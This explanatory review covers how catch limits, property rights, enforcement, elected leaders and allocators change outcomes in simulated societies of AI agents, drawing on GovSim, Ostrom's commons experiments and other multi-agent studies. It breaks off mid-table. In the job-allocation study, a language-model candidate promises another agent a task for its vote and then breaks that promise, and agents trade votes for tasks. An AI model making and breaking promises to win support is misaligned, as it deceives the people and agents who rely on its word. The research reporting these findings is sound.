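# How property rights, enforcement and governance rules change outcomes in simulated societies of AI agents

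## Simulated societies with and without rules

An agent society is a computer simulation in which several AI agents interact over many rounds and share resources, money or space. Researchers use these simulations to study how artificial agents cooperate, trade, cheat and govern themselves, and some also hope to learn about human societies. In many published runs, the agents use up a resource they all need or stop cooperating. The simulations where this happens usually have no property, courts, enforceable contracts or binding votes. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers add such rules to a comparable simulation and measure what changes.

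### Agents and dilemmas

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is a typical agent society. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) placed five agents beside a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them. The agents then talk in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below five tons, it no longer recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months, and most of the 2024 models exhausted their resource well before then.

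The agents in GovSim are language models, trained on a huge body of text before the simulation begins. The program sends each agent a written prompt describing its situation, its options and what has happened so far, then turns the written answer into an action. The agent's memory is also text, and the underlying model usually stays the same throughout the simulation. By contrast, an agent trained by reinforcement learning typically starts with no knowledge of what a fish or a fine is. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and over thousands or millions of rounds shifts toward actions that brought higher rewards.

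A rule normally affects a reinforcement learner only by blocking its moves or changing its rewards, so a prohibition with no consequence doesn't change its behaviour. A language-model agent has the prohibition in its prompt and may comply before anyone has been penalised.

The agents sharing the lake face a social dilemma, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did. Five agents can each take 10 tons from a full lake every month forever, because the 50 tons left behind double back to 100. If one agent takes 20 tons, it gains 10 tons now, but next month's stock is 80 tons instead of 100. To refill the lake, the group must then catch 20 tons less than usual, or 4 tons less each if they share the cut equally. The greedy agent is then 6 tons ahead, and each of the other four has lost 4 tons.

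A fishery is also a common-pool resource. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the 2009 economics Nobel for work on how communities manage shared resources, describes two features of such resources in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998). It is difficult to keep users out, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. It is also difficult to exclude people from public goods, such as national defence, but one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

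In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared pool. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, has a standard version with five players who each receive 10 units a round. A player who contributes *c* ends the round with 10 − *c* + 1.6 × (all contributions) / 5, so each unit contributed returns only 0.32 to its contributor. Each player ends with 16 if everyone contributes everything and 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, the free rider ends with 22.8 and the others with 12.8 each.

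### What an institution consists of

Here, an institution is a set of rules, together with whatever applies them, that determines who may do what and with what consequences. It has four parts: the rule, a way to monitor whether agents follow it, a consequence, and a procedure for settling who decides the other three.

*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) summarises a field experiment in Colombia by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis that shows all four parts. Villagers played a game about harvesting from a forest. In five villages, the experimenters announced a limit on time spent in the forest (the rule). Each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected per round (the monitoring) and lost money if caught over the limit (the consequence). The villagers had no say in any of this. They harvested more than villagers elsewhere who had no rule but could talk to each other. The limit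 was set at the level that would have been best for the group, so the overharvesting came from the other three parts or from the lack of conversation.

Simulations tend to make monitoring easy. In the first three studies of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), as in the earlier work on institutions for language-model agents that the paper reviews, a single engine applies the rules faithfully, without bribes or self-interest affecting enforcement. Simulations differ more in who makes the rules. The experimenter usually writes them, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) the agents draft them as short computer programs and vote on them.

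A declared rule is one that agents are told about but that nothing in the simulation enforces. An enforced rule is one that the simulation applies, by blocking an action or attaching a consequence to it. Suppose the five fishers have a limit of 10 tons and one of them tries to take 30 from a full lake. If the limit is merely declared, 70 tons leave the water and the remaining 30 grow back to 60. Enforcement can then take three forms:

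- Prevention stops the forbidden action before it takes effect. The program cuts the catch to 10 tons and the lake returns to 100.
- Deterrence lets the action happen and penalises it afterwards. The offender pays a fine, and the lake still stands at 60. The fine protects the fish only if the prospect of it changes what agents do.
- Restitution takes back what an agent wrongly took and returns it. Twenty tons go back into the water, and the lake recovers to 100 as under prevention, provided the catch can be undone.

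An institution-free sandbox is a simulation with no property, contracts, sanctions or binding votes beyond the basic rules of its game. Ostrom had earlier wanted an "institution free" baseline, in which every user holds the same position, so that she could then change one rule at a time. The original GovSim fits the description because, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, all its agents have symmetric roles and identical rights to extract. But every simulation has some rules, since its designers must decide whether agents move at once or in turn, and what they can see.

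### The same world twice

To find out what a rule does, an experimenter runs the world with and without it and keeps everything else the same, including the agents, payoffs, prompts, starting stock and number of rounds. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) came close to this in a small market of four buyers and four sellers. It changed only the trading rule and kept the same language models, the value each buyer placed on the good and each seller's costs. In a call market, where a program collects sealed bids and matches the best ones, the agents realised 88.6 percent of the possible gains from trade. When the program paired buyers and sellers at random to bargain, they realised 56.4 percent.

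The trading rule also changed which model performed better. Google's Gemini reached 100 percent in the call market but 35.2 percent in a continuous double auction, where agents arrive one by one and accept or post offers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reached 63.8 percent in the call market and 81.4 percent in the double auction. A ranking of the two models under a single rule would therefore have reflected the rule as well as the models. The evidence is narrow, covering one schedule of values and costs and ten markets of five periods for each pairing of model and rule. Every version had a trading rule, so the results compare rules with each other rather than with no rule.

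A reversal occurs when adding a rule, and changing nothing else, changes the direction of a finding. If the fishery collapses in most runs without a catch limit and survives in most runs with one, the limit has reversed the result. A rise in survival from one run in ten to three in ten is an improvement but not a reversal. Rules can also reverse a result for the worse, as when agents who traded well on their own trade less once a court exists. Since "collapse" can mean an empty lake in one study and the loss of most agents in another, any claim of a reversal has to state the threshold it uses.

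It is hard to change one rule in a simulated society while keeping everything else the same. Ostrom sorted rules into seven types according to what they change, including who may take part, which actions are allowed, what participants know and what they gain or lose. One reform can change several of these. A fine for overfishing requires someone to see who overfished, and publishing that record might restrain agents even if nobody ever paid a fine. A vote on a quota usually involves discussion. Some mechanisms, such as a bonus for good conduct, add resources to the simulation, and a society may last longer simply because it has more to share.

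When the agents are language models, the prompt may also explain differences between the worlds with and without rules. From a paragraph about inspectors and penalties, agents can infer what the designer regards as misconduct, and they may behave better because of the wording alone. A third version of the world can control for this by using a declared rule, which keeps the paragraph in the prompt but switches off the enforcement.

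Small samples also make results less certain. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to GovSim, the best model's survival rate dropped from 53 to 33 percent, a difference of three runs out of fifteen. Many studies also rely on one model, although models can differ widely in how much they cooperate without any rules. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured how often agents cooperated in a contribution game before it added any institution, with no manager and no communication. Claude agents cooperated 100 percent of the time, DeepSeek agents 64 percent, Grok agents 16 percent and Qwen agents never. A rule that promotes cooperation cannot raise the rate among the Claude agents and has the most room to raise it among the Qwen agents, so a test on either alone would provide little evidence of the rule's general effect.

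### Covenants and swords

Experimenters made this kind of comparison with people long before anyone made it with language models. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) asked whether users of a common-pool resource can hold themselves to agreements without an outside enforcer. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. They tested what happened when participants could talk, either once or repeatedly (covenants alone), when they could punish one another (swords alone), and when they could do both.

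Eight subjects sat at separate terminals, and each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could put each token into a safe market with a fixed return of 5 cents or into the common pool, where the average return fell as the group invested more. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. But a selfish player counts the fall in return on their own tokens and ignores the fall on everyone else's. When the average return declines in a straight line, selfish play by *n* players multiplies the group's best total by 2*n*/(*n* + 1). For eight players the factor is 16/9, which gives a Nash equilibrium of 64 tokens, or 8 each, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

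The pool's advantage over the safe market disappears at 72 tokens, twice the optimum of 36. At 64 tokens, the group earns 39 percent of the maximum surplus (64 × 8 compared with 36 × 36). Beyond 72, it earns less than it would in the safe market. A group with 25 tokens per member has 200 in total, enough to pass that point.

Theory predicted the same overuse in every condition, because talk binds nobody and punishing others costs the punisher money. The results for groups with 25 tokens come from Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, which draws largely on a 1994 book by the same three researchers:

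| Condition | Yield, % of maximum | Yield after fees and fines, % |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | 21 | – |
| One discussion | 55 | – |
| A discussion before every round | 73 | – |
| Sanctions, no talk | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion, sanctions imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| A discussion, then a vote by the subjects to adopt sanctions | 93 | 90 |

Discussion accounted for most of the improvement. Subjects who could talk repeatedly broke their agreements only 13 percent of the time, although no one enforced the agreements or could tell who had cheated. They could respond to cheating only by scolding the whole group, which they did. When each subject had 10 tokens, and so less temptation to cheat, repeated discussion raised the yield from 34 to 99 percent.

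When subjects could not talk but could pay to fine one another, they did so readily. They mostly fined heavy investors, but a few fines look like blind revenge by punished subjects on people they suspected of having fined them. The fees and fines used up the gain, leaving a net yield of 9 percent. That is below the 21 percent baseline without talk or sanctions, but Ostrom's 1998 account puts the baseline at −3 percent, which would make 9 percent a slight improvement. With either baseline, sanctions alone achieved very little. Later experiments with human subjects examined when punishment is worthwhile.

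The best result in the table, 93 percent of the maximum, comes from the four of six groups that chose to adopt a sanctioning system of their own. The two that declined earned 56 percent and broke their agreements 42 percent of the time. Groups that can agree on fines might have cooperated anyway, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the groups rather than the fines. The sanctioning games also showed each player's investment by terminal number, which the ordinary baseline did not, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the extra information.

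The researchers could largely rule out the possibility that discussion helped only because it let subjects work out the best joint investment. When Moir (1995), whose experiment Ostrom reports, told subjects the optimum, their behaviour changed for one round and then went back to what it had been. People also needed to agree on the optimum and to hear from each other when somebody broke the agreement.

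The prediction of overuse held when people could neither talk nor punish, but failed when similar people could do both. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a volume on the management of shared resources, treats this as a puzzle about human motives, since the selfish model fits one setting but not the other. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb like those the human subjects had described, such as investing more whenever the pool had just paid over 5 cents. In the baseline game, these simple agents reproduced the human pattern of surging and falling returns, and did far worse with 25 tokens than with 10. Overuse therefore seems easy to produce in a simulation without communication or punishment, and observing it there reveals little about what the same agents would do under other rules.

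When a simulated society without institutions collapses, the cause may be the agents rather than the missing rules. GovSim's agents talk every month and see every catch, so they are more like the groups in Ostrom's experiments that could talk than the groups that could not. Most of them still ran out of fish. The games differ, since Ostrom's laboratory pool starts afresh each round while an overfished lake stays depleted. Even so, a lack of conversation cannot explain those failures, and Piatti and colleagues trace most of them to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their own catches. Such agents might have depleted the lake under any rule that let them choose their catch, or an enforced limit might have saved it.

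## Exclusive rights to resources and to scarce work

A property right lets its owner decide how much to take and keep others away from the rest, whereas a catch limit fixes how much each agent may take. Two experiments gave some agents this kind of power. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), trained agents could drive one another away from patches of apples. In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), language-model agents could elect one agent to decide who got work. In both, exclusive control went together with steadier use of the scarce resource or work and with more inequality, though the two designs do not support that result equally well.

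### The arithmetic of ownership

Suppose a unit of some resource becomes two units by the next round if nobody takes it. A sole owner that leaves the unit gets two later instead of one now. If *n* agents share the next harvest equally, an agent that leaves the unit gets back only 2/*n* units, so it breaks even with two users and loses with three or more. The group gains a unit whenever one is left to grow, but only a sole owner is sure to gain by leaving it.

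The greedy fisher in the lake example came out ahead for the same reason, since it bore only a fifth of the loss it caused. If it had owned the lake, it would have borne the whole loss.

More generally, if each unit left behind grows into *g* units, one of *n* equal users gains by leaving a unit only when *g* is greater than *n*. Exclusive rights reduce *n* to one, but the owner must also expect to hold the resource long enough to collect the growth. If a unit doubles by the next round and the owner has probability *q* of still being in control, leaving the unit returns 2*q* on average, which is better than taking it only when *q* is above one half. An owner that others can easily drive out therefore has as much reason to take the unit immediately as someone using land open to everyone.

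Groups don't always follow this incentive. Ostrom's subjects restrained themselves once they could talk to each other, even though they owned nothing. An owner can also fail to see the benefit of waiting, as GovSim's agents often did.

### Territories in an orchard

Years before GovSim, Perolat and colleagues studied reinforcement learners that moved around a grid and earned rewards by collecting apples. Each agent saw only its surroundings and learned on its own from the rewards it earned. A collected apple grew back faster when other apples were nearby. The chance per time step was 10 percent with more than four apples within two squares, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. If the agents stripped an area, it stayed bare until the episode ended after 1,000 steps.

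Agents could also fire a "time-out beam", which removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing it earned no direct reward, and both the target and the agent that stopped to aim lost time they could have spent collecting apples.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. On a large open map, many agents were clumsy for roughly the first 900 training episodes, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

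From around episode 1,500, the harvest recovered. The agents had learned to use the beam to remove competitors when apples were scarce, and they gradually began using it when apples were plentiful too. Total collection eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended. The beam therefore reversed the collapse without any agent coming to own anything. At any given moment, some agents were in a time-out, so fewer were harvesting.

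To test whether ownership could emerge, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and generally kept the apples there growing. It collected more apples than the agents without a beam, which stripped most of the remaining map. As expected, the same kind of learner harvested sustainably when alone and unsustainably when it had ten rivals.

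One agent harvests more slowly than eleven, so the territory may have stayed healthy partly because of that slower pace rather than deliberate restraint. The single-agent run on the small map is better evidence of restraint, since even an agent moving at random sometimes cleared that map. Giving one agent a territory also did not save the commons as a whole, because most of the land was still open to eleven agents, who depleted it.

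In a separate comparison, rewards were more unequal where apple-growing regions were easier to defend. Every agent had a beam, and the three maps had the same number of apples in the same places. On one map, each region had a single entrance; on another, each had two more entrances; the third had no walls. This is the cleanest result in the paper because only the walls changed.

The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On the single-entrance map with equally rich regions, the other agents eventually caught up. They never caught up on a fourth map, where apples in one region grew closer together and regrew faster. With extra entrances or no walls, learning to guard first brought no lasting advantage.

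The beam also created its own social dilemma. Late in training, an agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

DeepMind later included versions of this game in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing trained agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes three of them. Commons Harvest: Open is an open orchard. Commons Harvest: Closed has walled rooms that a single agent can defend, which turns a hard group problem into several easier single-agent problems. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, it takes two agents to hold a room, and each has to trust the other to guard its door and not to overharvest.

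Agapiou and colleagues treat exclusion as the best solution that agents are likely to find in the walled version. They note that agents could in principle take turns and collect just as much with less inequality, but they had never seen agents learn to do so. Their main score, the average return per agent, would not have rewarded taking turns either, because the average is the same however the apples are divided.

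*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of harvesters in Commons Harvest, starting with one and adding others one at a time, with training at each step. One agent alone collected more than any larger group. Groups of two to four performed well in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven collapsed.

An apple left unpicked can be worth much more than two later apples, because the last one in a patch keeps the whole patch alive. The limit can therefore be higher than the two users that doubling would imply. If restraint pays while *g* is greater than *n*, we would expect a *g* between four and five to produce a collapse between four and five users. This is only a rough reading, since larger groups also find it harder to coordinate.

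Willis and colleagues then restored restraint without excluding anyone. Each of the seven agents kept a fraction *s* of its rewards and divided the rest equally among the others. In the doubling example, taking a unit is now worth only *s* to the taker, while leaving it is still worth 2/*n*. With seven agents, each gains more by leaving the unit when *s* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. In the orchard, the average group harvest was 295 apples when agents kept 33 percent of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29 percent. The orchard result matches the calculated threshold this closely partly by luck, because apples don't simply double.

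Even after this recovery, the seven agents collected less than one agent had alone. Willis and colleagues point out that with fully shared rewards, all seven would be better off if one harvested and the other six stayed in an empty corner. Exclusive use would then cause no inequality. The inequality in the walled orchard came from combining exclusive use with exclusive income, which the agents there had no way to separate.

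### Few experiments with property

Between 2025 and 2026, very few experiments assigned property rights to some agent societies and withheld them from otherwise identical ones. Dante's *Behavior in Silico* reconstructs the experiment of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with language-model agents, and varies property rights along with bargaining rules, governance, models and prompts. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), simulated agents adopt open, group-only or private access to their local resources. Because the agents choose the property regime themselves, it is harder to separate the regime's effects from differences between the agents that adopt each one.

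In one experiment with language-model agents, giving a single agent privileged access to a commons led to worse outcomes. In the king version of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, three peasants each take up to $30 from a pool of at most $120. A king then sees their choices and can take any amount of the remainder. Whatever the king leaves doubles, up to the $120 limit. Across eleven models, with five runs each, groups with a king survived all twelve rounds 72.7 percent less often than groups of equals. Their payoffs were also 14.6 percent less equal.

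A king can take from the pool as an owner could, but it can't keep the peasants out. If it leaves enough for the pool to refill, the peasants can take $90 of the $120 before the king's next turn, so the king can't be sure of collecting later what it leaves now. Even so, in surviving runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one.

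### Control over scarce work

Zhang and Shang studied jobs rather than natural resources. Each of their main simulated worlds had six initially identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and was permanently removed when it ran out. Without work or gifts, an agent would run out by day 13.

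Three cybersecurity puzzles became available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy. An automatic checker verified the solutions, and only correct ones created new energy, so agents could not earn any just by claiming to have worked. Agents could also send messages, give each other energy, run for office and vote.

The main experiment compared two kinds of elected office across twelve worlds, six with GPT agents and six with DeepSeek agents. In half of the worlds, the election winner was an allocator that assigned the day's puzzles. In the other half, the winner was a figurehead, and the program assigned the puzzles at random. Campaigns and voting were identical, so any difference should come from the power over work rather than from having a leader.

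Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Their main measure, economic differentiation, is the average over the whole run of two Gini coefficients, one for the number of tasks each agent had received and one for the energy it held. The table gives the results for the allocator worlds minus those for the figurehead worlds.

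| Difference made by an allocator | GPT | DeepSeek | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic differentiation | +0.122 | +0.047 | +0.085 |
| Inequality in tasks received | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| Inequality in energy held | +0.230 | +0.069 | +0.149 |
| Days on which work went unallocated | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Longest exclusion from work, in days | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Allocators made the worlds more unequal, but they also handed out work more reliably and shortened the longest time anyone was left out. The evidence for the increase in inequality only just meets the threshold that Zhang and Shang had registered. Of the 400 ways to divide the twelve worlds into two conditions while keeping the models balanced, 10 give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the exact *p* is 0.025.

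Nearly all the added inequality was in energy. Allocators assigned tasks to themselves more often than the lottery assigned them to figureheads, but tasks were distributed only slightly less equally among agents. The tasks are puzzles that differ in difficulty and reward, so an agent can receive its share of them and still earn little. The energy measure also counts agents that have dropped out as having zero energy, so it reflects which agents had run out as well as which were rich.

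Successful work was rare, too. Across all twelve worlds, agents solved 62 puzzles, or about five per world, and earned 944 units of energy, compared with the 2,736 they started with. One or two lucky solutions could therefore considerably change how energy was distributed in a world.

In the allocator worlds, candidates also made ten promises of access to work, and three times an agent exchanged its vote for a task. Neither happened in the figurehead worlds, where the figurehead had no work to offer. One candidate promised another agent a task and first pick of the category in return for its support. The candidate won, gave the three tasks to others and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

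Zhang and Shang also ran a world with no productive work. The agents sent 83 messages, held elections and chose resource packs for the group, but made no transfers to each other. Zhang and Shang conclude that balances, communication and a way to pay were not enough to lead to exchange without production. But this result comes from a single world, and all six agents dropped out because they reached a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy. A gift of energy could not have kept any of them in the world, so they had little reason to ask for one.

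In four further worlds with an allocator, agents could still see and transfer their energy, but running out no longer had any effect. Compared with four matched worlds, transfers fell from 41 to 1, and gifts that kept a recipient from dropping out fell from 12 to 0. The agents still competed for control of work, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access. It makes sense that gifts would stop when nobody needed them, but 39 of the 40 lost transfers came from the two GPT worlds. The increase in promises over the matched worlds came entirely from the two DeepSeek worlds.

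The longest exclusion from work was also 3.75 days longer when energy was symbolic. Some of that increase may be because all six agents lasted the full 25 days in these worlds, which left more time for promises, elections and long exclusions to accumulate.

Changes to the wording mattered much less. In one set of four worlds, Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive, and all the agents still ran out of energy. In another set, they replaced the political vocabulary with neutral symbols, and agents still competed for the power to allocate work. The allocator worlds are therefore less likely to have differed merely because words such as "leader" prompted the models to act out politics, although the neutral version had no figurehead worlds for comparison.

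### Continuity and inequality

Perolat and colleagues' orchard experiments and Zhang and Shang's *AI Agent Economics* test different rules. The orchard experiments compared places where agents could keep others out with places where they could not. In *AI Agent Economics*, the program reserved each puzzle for the agent assigned to it under both kinds of officeholder, and the experiment changed who chose that agent. It therefore provides evidence about giving one agent discretion over exclusive rights, but little about how exclusive rights compare with open access.

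In the orchard, "continuity" means that the apples keep growing, but for Zhang and Shang it means that someone hands out work on more days and that no agent waits as long for its next task. Their agents lasted only about 11 of the 25 days on average across both conditions, so a more regular supply of work is not evidence of a thriving economy.

The result on inequality is more consistent. In the orchard, inequality depended on how defensible the land was, and among the language-model agents it changed in the same direction for both models. But both experiments gave exclusive control to a few agents, and neither tried dividing it equally among all of them. Twelve equal, secure plots might have preserved the apples without making anyone much richer than the rest.

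### The difference between a power and a right

Perolat and colleagues described the lone agent's territory as "privatized", but the agent had only the power to exclude others. If it had stopped firing the beam, the other agents would have had no reason to stay away. A legal property right places a duty on everyone else, and someone other than the owner enforces that duty, so the owner can expect to keep its apples even when it is asleep, weak or far away.

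This difference affects restraint by changing *q*, the probability that an agent still controls the resource once it has grown. In Melting Pot's Territory games, agents claim walls by painting them and earn rewards from the walls they hold. A rival can paint over a claim or destroy the wall, and an agent that is hit twice disappears along with all its claims. In one version, every agent starts with its own room, and a peaceful division is easy to maintain. But once an agent leaves its room to invade another's, its neighbours gain by invading the room it left. Agapiou and colleagues warn that this conflict can spread and leave everyone worse off.

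Agents can sometimes trade on the basis of possession alone, without property rights. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents that needed both fruit and greens but usually gathered only one of them each day. At a campfire each night, the agents learned to drop half a unit of food and pick up what a partner had dropped. Nothing marked the dropped food as anyone's. The agents learned to avoid being cheated by their partners, but third parties sometimes took the food.

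The reserved puzzles in *AI Agent Economics* are closer to a legal right. The program kept other agents out of a reserved puzzle, so the agent assigned to it did not have to defend it. But the right covered only one task and gave the agent no claim to another the next day. The voter whose candidate broke its promise had no one to appeal to and could only vote differently next time.

The holder of a legal right can usually also transfer it. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) discusses the Coase theorem, which says that when property rights are clear and bargaining costs are low, the outcome is efficient whichever party holds the right. If an upstream firm has the right to pollute, a downstream firm can pay it to produce less. Who holds the right still determines who pays. The territory holder in the orchard could not charge rent or sell its land, and the excluded agents had nothing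 to offer it. Some of the inequality there may have arisen because the agents could not bargain over access.

Language models might respect ownership without enforcement, since they already have views about who owns what. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, asked 24 model configurations and 108 people to divide 100 points between rival claimants in 42 short scenarios. The models tended to split ownership more evenly than the people did. When others publicly recognised a later holder as the owner, the models gave that holder 16 points more on average, while people gave almost 4 points less. A public register of owners might therefore have some influence on language-model agents even without enforcement. But the models were judging other people's disputes and had nothing to gain by taking the property themselves.

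## A shared fishery with elected leaders, returned catches and binding laws

Researchers working with GovSim have kept its lake shared and changed how the agents govern it. In 2026, separate teams added elected leaders, a vote that returns a greedy agent's catch to the water, and laws that the agents write themselves. Judging each addition requires knowing how the agents manage without it, which has changed a good deal since 2024.

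### The fishery in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran three versions of GovSim: the fishery, a pasture where shepherds grazed sheep, and a river that factory owners polluted. All three used the same numbers. They tested 16 language models, running each five times per version. All five agents in a group ran on the same model.

In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and version, no run lasted the full twelve months. In 30, the agents used up all 100 units in the first month of every run. Only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all five runs of any version, both in the fishery. GPT-4o had the best overall record, surviving 8 of 15 runs, but its fishers were overcautious. They caught about 71 tons each over the year out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

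Survival depended heavily on whether the shared resource was presented as a fishery, a pasture or a river. GPT-4-turbo survived every run in the fishery and none in the pasture. Claude 3 Opus survived four of five runs in the pasture but used up the river in the first month every time. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river were harder because agents had to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Since the rules and payoffs were the same in all three versions, a missing institution cannot explain why a model succeeded in one and failed in another.

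The agents could coordinate only through their monthly conversation. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived most often, overuse of the resource rose by about 22 percent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below what the resource could sustain. Only 1 percent of their remarks punished someone or excused a large catch, so the conversations helped mainly by setting limits in advance. When the researchers asked the models to choose a harvest in isolation, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time.

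Piatti and colleagues found that adding one sentence to each agent's memory could also prevent collapse. They used it to tell agents the largest harvest that would not shrink the stock and to warn them what would happen if everyone took more. They called this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Average survival rose by four months. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B went from surviving no runs to surviving all five.

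This reversal happened without any institution, since no agent gained a right, a power or a reason to fear punishment. By contrast, when Moir told human subjects the best joint investment, their behaviour changed for only one round. Many agents running on the 2024 models seem to have been willing to take less once they knew how much to leave.

### Newer models without rules

Later teams have repeated the GovSim experiments with other models. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the original results, but found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, 2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the universalization sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. When Curvo mixed models in one group, the stronger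 models led the weaker ones to behave more like them.

Model size mattered less by 2026. In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) found that several recent small models could sustain the resource, particularly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They also concluded that most of the benefit of universalization came from the numbers in the prompt rather than the moral principle. Prompts that gave explicit quantities consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones.

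The groups of equals in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also did well, although they could not talk. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B each survived all five runs, and o4-mini survived two. However, this game tempts agents less than GovSim does. Each agent receives a third of a dollar for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a dollar for every dollar the group leaves in the pool, so an agent that takes an extra dollar immediately gains only a twelfth of a dollar.

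Reinforcement learners can also sustain the fish stock in GovSim's lake. *Kant-Q* (2026) introduces an algorithm that learns one action for all the agents, which amounts to building universalization into the training. After training, each agent caught 120 tons over twelve months, the most the lake can sustain. With another training method in the same study, the fish stock also lasted all twelve months, and agents caught an average of 113 tons each. But they shared the fish less equally and overfished in 16 percent of their monthly turns.

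Collapse is therefore no longer the usual outcome in an unregulated lake. A rule may look effective with a weak 2024 model because it supplies arithmetic the model could not do, but add little with a newer model.

### How many agents the lake can feed

Some lakes cannot support their users, however well the users cooperate. Let *S* be the stock at the start of a month, *H* the group's total catch and *C* the lake's capacity. The stock next month is the smaller of *C* and 2(*S* − *H*). The stock stays level when the group catches half of it, so the largest catch that can continue indefinitely is *C*/2, taken from a full lake.

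In the original GovSim, agents could go without fish and remain in the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm, added a requirement that each agent eat 7 units of food a round. If an agent's catch falls short, it draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the simulation permanently.

Five agents need 35 units a round. A lake with a capacity of 100 sustains a catch of 50, which leaves 15 to spare. At a capacity of 65, the sustainable catch is 32.5, slightly too little for five agents. At 56, it is 28, exactly enough for four. The lake can't feed all five indefinitely if its capacity is below 70.

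Overfishing quickly makes the shortage worse. Suppose the lake holds 56 units, nobody has savings, and each of the five agents takes 7 every round. After the first round, 21 units remain and grow to 42. After the second, 7 remain and grow to 14, but the agents need 35 in total for the third round.

The number of agents the lake can support falls just as fast. It can feed four at the start, three when it holds 42 units and can sustain a catch of 21, and only one when it holds 14 units, so a group that has to shrink loses more members the longer it waits.

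Food from elsewhere can also cover the shortage. At a capacity of 56, the sustainable catch is 7 units per round below what five agents need, or 84 units over twelve rounds. A store of that size would keep everyone alive if the agents limited their catch to 28 units per round and shared the stored food.

### Leaders with no power over the catch

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In the main version, eight agents share the resource for up to six cycles. The resource grows by a random factor between one and three each cycle, doubling on average. Four of the agents are candidates, prompted to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward ahead of their own, while competitive ones try to earn more than everyone else.

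In each cycle, the candidates write agendas for managing the resource, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. All eight then privately choose how much to harvest. Only the leader sees how much each agent actually took. The leader writes a report, which need not be honest, and opens the group's discussion.

The winning agenda is therefore a declared rule. A leader can recommend a limit, expose an agent that exceeded it and steer the conversation, but cannot set anyone's catch, fine anyone or take fish back.

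Even so, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 percent longer. These figures come from 640 runs covering all the leadership conditions, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows two sets of runs in which the prompts encouraged honesty. "Appointed" leaders kept the role throughout, and their figures are averages over the four types of character.

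| Model and group | Leader | Runs surviving all six cycles, % | Cycles survived | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | None | 0 | 1.9 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | Appointed | 53 | 3.8 | 167 |
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | Elected | 63 | 4.5 | 179 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | None | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | Appointed | 47 | 3.4 | 131 |
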